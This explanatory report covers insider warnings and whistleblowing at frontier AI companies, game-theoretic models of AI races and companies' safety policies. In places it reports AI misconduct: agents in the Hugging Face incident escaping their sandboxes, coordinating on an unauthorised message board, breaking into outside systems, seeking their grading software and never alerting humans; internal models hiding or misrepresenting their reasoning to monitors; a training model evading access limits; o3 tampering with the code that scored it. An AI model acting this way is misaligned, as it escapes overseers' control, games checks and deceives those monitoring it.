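# Insider warnings about the race between frontier AI companies, and whether employee whistleblowing can check it

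## Background: the companies, the people who warn, and the forms a warning can take

Since 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of advanced artificial intelligence have warned that their employers are building powerful systems faster than they can make them safe. Many of them blame a race, in which each company expects to lose something important if a rival reaches more capable AI first. Some are whistleblowers in the usual sense, who disclosed something their employer had kept from the public. Many others disclosed nothing but said, having seen the work up close, that it was dangerous. It is unclear whether either kind of warning can slow a race, because a company that listens to its staff and slows down may let a competitor take the lead.

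### The companies and what their staff can see

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, uses "frontier" for only the most capable foundation models. Foundation models take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then serve many purposes. The report's examples of frontier models from March 2025 came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Under this definition, a company that falls behind can stop being a frontier company. Most of the employees who have warned under their own names worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, which currently make the most capable systems, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

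Staff at these companies work with models that the public has never used. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning in tests or given the monitors a misleading version of it. Some staff want to keep the strongest models inside the company, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Outsiders can check almost none of this by testing the public products, and they can't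 tell from unnamed sources how many employees share the worry.

Launch decisions are also visible only to insiders. David Robinson, who led transparency work in OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ* (2026), which follows a Bloomberg report, says that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework (its published rules on which AI capabilities require which tests and safeguards) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. He thought his colleagues capable and well-meaning, but he complained of a problem that no test of a finished model would have shown: the company moved from one launch to the next without a break, which left no room for the caution the work needed.

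Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report critics' claim that OpenAI and Anthropic talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour the companies already in front. Curi and colleagues themselves think it reckless to dismiss people who have seen the unreleased models. The charge of hype fits a chief executive better than an employee who asks for training to stop, or one who signs a letter anonymously for fear of punishment. But people with early access to a model mostly learn what that model can do now. Their access is much less useful for judging whether its successors will escape human control, and researchers with similar access disagree about that.

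### The Hugging Face incident

Warnings since the summer of 2026 often refer to an incident at OpenAI. In July the company was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, with their safeguards reduced so that the test would show their full ability. The models ran as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, inside closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident for the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of that work, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had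 used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. According to NPR, one agent led the attack and about 700 followed. OpenAI (2026) at first explained the behaviour as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the outside investigators found that the agents already had a way to cheat and that most of those in the attack were seeking the software that would grade them. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models and five days before OpenAI told the public.

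OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the event a "warning shot", acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realize that the board existed or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. So some employees had relevant information about six weeks before the break-in, and it would have been useful if it had reached the right people inside the company, even if it had never become public.

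OpenAI controlled what outsiders learned. It limited the investigators to the period from 7 to 13 July. By the company's own account, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July, after that period ended. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the intrusion into OpenAI itself worried him much more than the one into Hugging Face.

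### Whistleblowing and insider warnings

Most scholars of whistleblowing use a definition from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the American management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. The paper defines whistleblowing as disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers", to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them.

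Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing includes former members of an organisation, so a researcher can resign first and blow the whistle afterwards. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so they have to tell someone else. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for slower progress was not whistleblowing, because he runs Anthropic. The practice can be illegitimate without being illegal. Near and Miceli take "illegitimate" from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation's authority covers what its members and society accept as proper. A member who dislikes a legitimate practice and suggests a better one is expressing a different kind of dissent. The recipient may be inside or outside the organisation. Some earlier writers counted only disclosures to outsiders, but Near and Miceli include both, partly on the ground that nobody had yet compared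 them.

For AI, the definition needs to include danger as well as wrongdoing, because a company may create a serious hazard that only its staff can see while doing something that most people accept and no rule forbids. Whistleblowing then means a current or former member of an organisation disclosing wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it.

An insider warning is a statement by a current or former employee that the company's work is dangerous, whether or not it reveals anything secret. Insider warnings overlap with whistleblowing but are not the same. An accountant who reports fraud at an AI company is a whistleblower but is not warning of danger from AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave an insider warning when he wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, but he did not disclose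 anything his employer was doing. Robinson's essay partly fits both categories. He gave his judgement that OpenAI's culture does not work, but he also described a particular fault that a board or a regulator can check. He wrote that a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and that the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have.

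### From a word with a manager to an open letter

The least public form of warning is a concern raised with a manager. After Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026, employees at several AI companies urged their top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. The New York Times reported this in an article, reprinted by The Irish Times, for which its reporters spoke to a dozen employees. Few such concerns become public, so outsiders can't tell how often staff raise them or how often managers act on them.

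A report to a regulator takes the matter outside the organisation without necessarily making it public. In a Canadian hospital case, Susan Ray first complained internally that a nurse was dealing inappropriately with psychologically disturbed patients. When that had no effect, she complained to Ontario's nursing regulator, and her colleagues became angry with her. Near and Miceli report that many people likewise complain internally first, then go outside the organisation when nothing happens.

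In a leak, internal material reaches a reporter, usually with no name attached. The material can be as slight as the messages the same New York Times article quotes from a group chat among Anthropic employees, one of whom wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. The messages are weak evidence about the technology but somewhat better evidence that Coxon was not an isolated case, since the people writing them weren't addressing the press.

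Coxon announced his resignation in a series of posts on X, in which he accused both his employers of "gambling with our lives". KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, describes him as relatively junior and notes that the posts gained attention after the more senior Hubinger responded. Near and Miceli borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" (saying what is wrong) and "exit" (leaving). A public resignation combines the two, and the employee can do it only once.

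An open letter spreads the risk of speaking out across many people. The best-known example is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which current and former employees published in June 2024. The signatories listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and manipulation to a loss of control over AI that might end in human extinction, and they asked for more openness and for protection of people who speak up. Time counted thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and reported that six of the thirteen were anonymous. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) that the current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously feared retaliation.

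### Why most AI warnings are forecasts

Near and Miceli open their paper with an employee who tells the press that managers refuse to correct flaws in a nuclear power plant. An inspector can visit the plant and look at the flaws. Most AI warnings cannot be inspected this way because they are forecasts, such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction, or judgements about priorities. They seldom allege that a company broke a law. Coxon wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jan Leike, who had helped lead an OpenAI team working on the risks of very capable models, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Both statements may be right, but they give an investigator little to examine.

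On Near and Miceli's account, people are more likely to report a practice when the harm looks serious and the evidence is unambiguous. AI researchers who expect a catastrophe foresee extreme harm but largely lack unambiguous evidence. Their bosses also agree that AI is dangerous, a difficulty the employee at the nuclear plant did not face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could cause grievous harm to the world. A general warning therefore contradicts nothing the company has said, and the company can accept it and carry on. It is harder for the company to do that with a specific fact. NPR reports that outside researchers have found further incidents with OpenAI's agents, which they say the company knew about and kept quiet. An employee who had reported one of those incidents at the time would have been a whistleblower by any definition.

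The difference also affects which contracts a warning might break. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even with public facts. A forecast that contains no secrets doesn't break a confidentiality agreement, but it may well break a non-disparagement agreement. A company can strengthen either agreement by tying money to it, especially vested equity (shares or similar units that an employee has already earned). Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment for raising a concern.

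People keep quiet partly because they fear retaliation and partly because they doubt that reporting will do any good. Near and Miceli cite a survey published in 1981 by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that oversees federal employment. The board approached 12,000 federal employees, and 65 per cent answered. About 80 per cent of respondents ranked the chance that reporting would do any good among their two most important considerations, while about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation. If AI researchers resemble those civil servants, the belief that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway could keep as many of them quiet as any contract.

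### Chronology

In May 2024 it came out that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements, and *A Right to Warn* followed on 4 June. In 2025 US senators introduced a first federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and California enacted a frontier AI law that includes such protections. In February 2026 the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, named in FutureParty's *AI Leaders Raise AI Alarm Bells*, left Anthropic, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported an OpenAI researcher's departure over ethical concerns in the same week. The Hugging Face incident happened in July. That month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by Fortune's (2026) count, asked in a letter for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the incident on 26 August, Coxon resigned on 8 September,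 and Robinson explained his departure in *The Atlantic* in October. On 24 November Mills reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest models.

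## Why competition could make AI development less safe

Many insiders blame competition for the kind of haste that David Robinson described at OpenAI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a company could otherwise spend on more capable AI.
2. A company gains a great deal by reaching more capable AI first, or loses a great deal if a rival does.
3. If the company that gets there first has been careless, the harm falls on everyone, including its rivals.
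4. Each company therefore does less safety work than it would without rivals, and all of them end up with more risk than any of them wants.

The first step has good support. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that until training runs met the new requirements "people are unable to proceed with their workloads". The second and third steps are judgements about technology that nobody has built yet. The fourth is supposed to follow from the others, but it is hard to work out in words how much a race would reduce safety, or when it would not reduce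 it at all, so several researchers have used mathematical models.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short model that later work on AI races has built on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

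A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how bad the team considers a rival's win. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ, which is smaller than e, and it chooses safety level s. The follower can then do one of two things:

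- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and that outcome is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the follower expects (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake. Because it starts Δ behind, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, and a working AI of its own is worth 1, so it expects about s − Δ.

The follower prefers to overtake when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader that wants to stay in front can therefore set s no higher than Δ/e. It has no reason to set s lower, since that would add risk in a race it was already winning. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the result Armstrong and colleagues give. If Δ is at least e, the leader can choose total safety and still stay in front.

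Suppose the leader's capability lead, Δ, is 0.2. If enmity, e, is 1, the leader chooses a safety level, s, of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e is 0.4, it chooses s = 0.5 and the chance falls to 50 per cent. In the second case, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.3 (a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.6 to it). If both had chosen total safety, the leader would still have won and both expected payoffs would have been twice as high, at 1 and 0.6. That outcome is unstable because a follower facing a perfectly safe leader can cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to nearly 0.8.

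These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured Δ or e for a real company. The model also assumes that the race has one finishing line and that only the winner's precautions matter. The second assumption fits badly with the Hugging Face incident, in which the models that broke out were still being tested. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general model of two rival states, which gives the same s = Δ/e as a limiting case. In one version, the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. This makes the race more dangerous, because safety becomes partly a public good and each side relies on the other to provide some of it.

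### More competitors and more information

In the original model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A large µ means that capability tends to matter more than skimping on precautions. With µ = 0.6 and e = 1, the average gap between the top two is 0.2 when two teams race and 0.1 when five do, so the average chance of disaster rises from 80 to 90 per cent. The exception is when µ is large and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

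More surprisingly, information can increase the danger. Suppose again that µ = 0.6 and e = 1, but neither of two teams knows even its own capability. Each then chooses s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent instead of 80. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether taking fewer safety precautions would put it ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that this ignorance is always the safest condition. It is less clear whether a team that knows its own capability should also learn its rivals'. With two teams, µ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, their formulas give a 73 per cent chance of disaster when everyone's capability is public and 82 per cent when each team knows only its own. So even in the original model, openness doesn't always make a race more dangerous.

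Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify the result further by adding luck. In their model a higher score only makes winning more likely, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much more likely. A side whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55 per cent of the time when m = 1, and about 98 per cent when m = 20. When m is low, cutting corners barely improves a side's chance of winning, so both sides cut few. Publishing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they turn out to be far apart, and much harder if they turn out to be close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the second effect outweighs the first only when m is above about 6. An employee who discloses how dangerous a model is may also reveal how capable it is, which could intensify or ease competition depending on how high m is in the AI race.

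Nobody knows how decisive the race between frontier AI companies is, meaning how much a small lead determines who wins. Decisiveness is probably high when a new technology improves on an existing one, because everyone can see how effort turns into results. It is probably low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works at all. Frontier AI companies have mostly been improving on their own last model, which suggests that decisiveness is high. But several companies sell models of similar ability, so being slightly behind has not so far meant losing everything.

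### When rules help, and whether people behave this way

A race does not always call for regulation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers moving towards a prize in rounds. Careless developers move faster, but they run a risk p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose the prize is large and near, and carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two careless developers then earn 1.5 times as much per round as two careful ones, and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both would do better by being careful once p exceeds 0.33, because 1.5 × (1 − p) is then below 1. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so carelessness keeps spreading until p exceeds 0.78.

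Regulation helps when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, careful behaviour spreads without it, and below 0.33, according to Han and colleagues, regulation only delays a worthwhile benefit. That last finding does not transfer well to the dangers insiders warn about, because welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, which excludes people outside the race. If a failure could kill people who never entered the race, a risk far below 0.33 would justify regulation.

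*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested 338 real people rather than imaginary players. Paired participants chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps, paid more immediately and raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

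The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. Exploratory analysis found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and that players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. The evidence on race position is weak, since part of it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The response to the opponent was much more consistent. Unsafe play put only the player's own winnings at risk, so the experiment covers the second step of the argument but not the third. The results do suggest that people in a race respond more to what their rival does than to the size of the risk.

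*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that push a shared technology forward at a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop too. If the firms cannot observe one another well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will quit first. Journalists often describe the companies' position instead as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so even a trustworthy promise from a rival to stop would not persuade it to stop. The situation in the model is more hopeful, because reliable monitoring could be enough to end the race. The model also fits what the companies' staff asked for in July 2026. In their petition, "Pacing the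 Frontier", they accepted that no company can slow down alone and urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow everyone.

### Objections to the argument, and reasons to race anyway

Plenty of industries compete fiercely and still sell safe products. A company whose AI injures people may face lawsuits, lose business customers and attract regulators, so some safety work pays for itself. In Han and colleagues' model, careful behaviour wins without any regulation when carelessness is likely enough to hurt the careless developer. But when one winner takes everything, that risk has to reach about 70 per cent, even if carelessness makes a developer only 10 per cent faster. Courts and customers can also punish only a failure that they can see, trace to one company and make it pay for. That covers a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice, but not a disaster that costs more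 than the company owns, or a danger in a model that the company uses only internally. These incentives are therefore a good reason to doubt that competition makes AI products shoddy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it makes catastrophe more likely.

Others worry that talk of a race helps to create one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh among those who have argued that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation over responsible development. If people copy the carelessness they see in a rival, they may also copy carelessness they only imagine. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a Cold War example. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles in huge numbers. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were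 wrong, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. AI companies do have real rivals with comparable products, so dropping the word "race" would not end the competition. But a company can overestimate how close its rivals are or underestimate how much they care about safety, and in these models either mistake makes development less safe.

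Anthropic's chief executive gives a reason for a careful company to take part in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, and that the danger depends heavily on what safeguards they add, how carefully they train a model, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a careful company that left would give up its place to a less careful one.

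Armstrong and colleagues' model shows when this would be true, although they do not use it that way. Suppose that e = 1 and that three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55. The leader can set s at 0.3 without falling behind. If it leaves, the new leader can set s at only 0.05, so the departure makes everyone less safe. If the capabilities are instead 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the leader can set s at only 0.1. If it leaves, the new leader can set s at 0.4, so the departure makes everyone safer. Amodei's argument therefore depends on which companies would be left and how close their capabilities would be.

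A company can also influence its rivals by publishing safety research or setting an example, which the model leaves out. Anthropic can point to some evidence of this. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which Mowshowitz severely criticizes the company's change of policy, grants that its first safety framework led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and that the idea then entered state law in California and New York. But a strong extra competitor also gives the others another reason to hurry, and nobody has found a way to weigh the two effects. The argument should be checked carefully because it is very convenient for anyone who already runs an AI company, though that does not make it wrong.

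Axios reports that American companies and officials fear that if the United States slowed down alone, it would hand the lead to China, where freely downloadable models are closing the gap. In the model, a leader can slow down for safety only by as much as its lead, so the fear is reasonable if the American lead is small. How much weight the fear deserves depends on e. Someone who thinks Chinese success would be as bad as a catastrophe should set e at 1 and accept a great deal of risk, but e should be far lower for someone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction, because most people would prefer almost any outcome in which humanity survives.

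*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between countries. It assumes that racing to build superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium, since the risk can outweigh the benefit of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states competing over risky technology, finds that, provided the rivalry is moderate or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country will hold off using the technology until it catches up. Fear of China is an argument against slowing down alone, but it has little force against the joint slowdown that the staff petition asks for, although somebody would have to check that China was complying.

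### What the companies' own rules say about rivals

If the theory is right, companies should be reluctant to promise precautions that hold whatever their rivals do. Their safety frameworks are a fair place to check this, because companies write and publish them in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made theirs depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, and normally requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases a model that reaches either. The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a system at one of those levels without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

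- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to back up the claim.

OpenAI argues that a rival's unguarded system would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It says the third condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows this, but only with safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is milder than the clause because it mentions only a rival that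 "releases a high-risk system", whereas under the clause the rival need only have developed one.

A company that kept to these conditions could never become the least careful in the field. But the first condition is weak, because once a dangerous system is available, each further system adds only a little to the overall risk. Several companies could each pass the test in turn and together add a lot of risk. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, already considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models.

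OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios reported that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, after determining that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the earlier commitment as one to pause both development and deployment. The new policy also added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a model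 that it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The appendix remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development resembles the argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes the passage about pace in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

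The new policy closely resembles s = Δ/e because the smaller Anthropic's lead is, the less its rules require it to hold back. Even without a lead, it would still have some obligations, since it also promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, with outside review of the reports. The old pledge was probably weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was to blame for giving people the impression of a stronger pledge.

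Mowshowitz replies that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. If *Racing to Ruin* is right, this is a serious harm, because each firm will stop only when it believes the others will, so a joint halt depends partly on companies' reputations for keeping their word.

Companies have nevertheless slowed down alone. OpenAI did so in August, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Those decisions count against the strongest form of the argument, in which no company can ever wait. They count less against the model of the race, which allows a leader to use its lead to be more cautious. A pause in releases also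 reduces a company's sales but does not necessarily put it behind its rivals, since it can go on training models that it does not sell. Anthropic acknowledged in its roadmap of 19 October that rules about releasing dangerous models may need to be accompanied by rules about the speed of research itself. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans to produce a policy on that speed by the middle of January.

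## What insiders have said about pressure to move fast, and what supports it

If competition squeezes safety work, the people who do that work should notice first. Since 2024 they have complained that companies cut safety tests short, broke promises of resources for safety research, and overruled or disbanded their safety teams. They have also forecast catastrophe, often in the same resignation letters as the complaints. Emails, budgets and timetables can confirm the complaints but not the forecasts.

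### Tests squeezed in before a launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, under which a "preparedness" team tests models for catastrophic dangers. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had completed these tests in a single week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

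A member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed to the newspaper that the tests had been done in a week. He called the timing "squeezed" but thought a week had been enough. His team had rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

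Both sides therefore agree about the week and the rush, which is rare in these disputes, but disagree about whether it mattered. For GPT-4o it probably didn't, since even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. But they were dismayed to see OpenAI treat its new procedure as an afterthought.

William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, described a similar habit. The same article quotes him as saying on a podcast that he had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work, done to meet a shipping date. He resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, so his account supports a pattern at earlier launches but does not corroborate what happened during the week of those tests.

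In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the time for testing models at OpenAI had shrunk again. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, the story was based on eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said they now had days to evaluate a new model. Some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

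By comparison, testers had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. They found its worrying capabilities only after two months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). If o3 had similar hidden abilities, a week might not have been long enough to find them.

OpenAI's system card, or safety-testing report, for o3 and the smaller o4-mini gives one testing time that does not depend on unnamed sources. OpenAI writes that METR, which later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, spent 15 days testing the models.

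| Model | Reported testing time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Unnamed testers |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week, for the catastrophic-risk tests | Three unnamed people and a member of the preparedness team |
| o3 (2025) | Days, for some testers under a week | Unnamed staff and outside testers |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | 15 days, for METR's tests | OpenAI's system card |

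The testing times for GPT-4 and GPT-4o measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 cover the whole period in which testers had the model, while the week for GPT-4o covers one set of tests that the team had rehearsed. OpenAI also says that automation has made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of a drop in testing time from months to days, but outsiders can't tell how much.

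METR's work on o3 suggests that even a short test can find something important. In 5 of 24 attempts to make a computing operation run faster, o3 tampered with the code that scored its work. But METR warned that tests of a finished model provide only limited assurance. A model might hide what it can do, and its written output would not necessarily reveal this, so six more months of the same tests might not have solved the problem.

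The Financial Times' sources also made two narrower complaints that anyone can compare with OpenAI's own documents. One was that testers received "checkpoints", versions saved before training had finished, instead of the model released to the public. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini, an earlier model, does list a near-final checkpoint among the versions evaluated. OpenAI says its checkpoints are almost identical to the finished models. The o3 system card says that outside assessors, as a group, had early checkpoints and the final candidates, although METR evaluated only early versions.

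The other complaint was about fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further to see how a determined person could misuse it. OpenAI had committed to these tests, but the newspaper reported that it had run them only on older, weaker models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that the safety report for o3-mini gives such a result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. The lack of a result for o3-mini supports the complaint, though it doesn't show that the newer models were dangerous.

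The sources blamed the hurry on competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Sam Altman had already said something similar on the record. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases in response. He did not say that testing would be shortened, but an earlier launch leaves less time for the work before it, and three months later OpenAI's testers were complaining that they had too little time.

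### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company.

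Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team had never received close to 20 per cent. Its computing power came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published one set of experiments, in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

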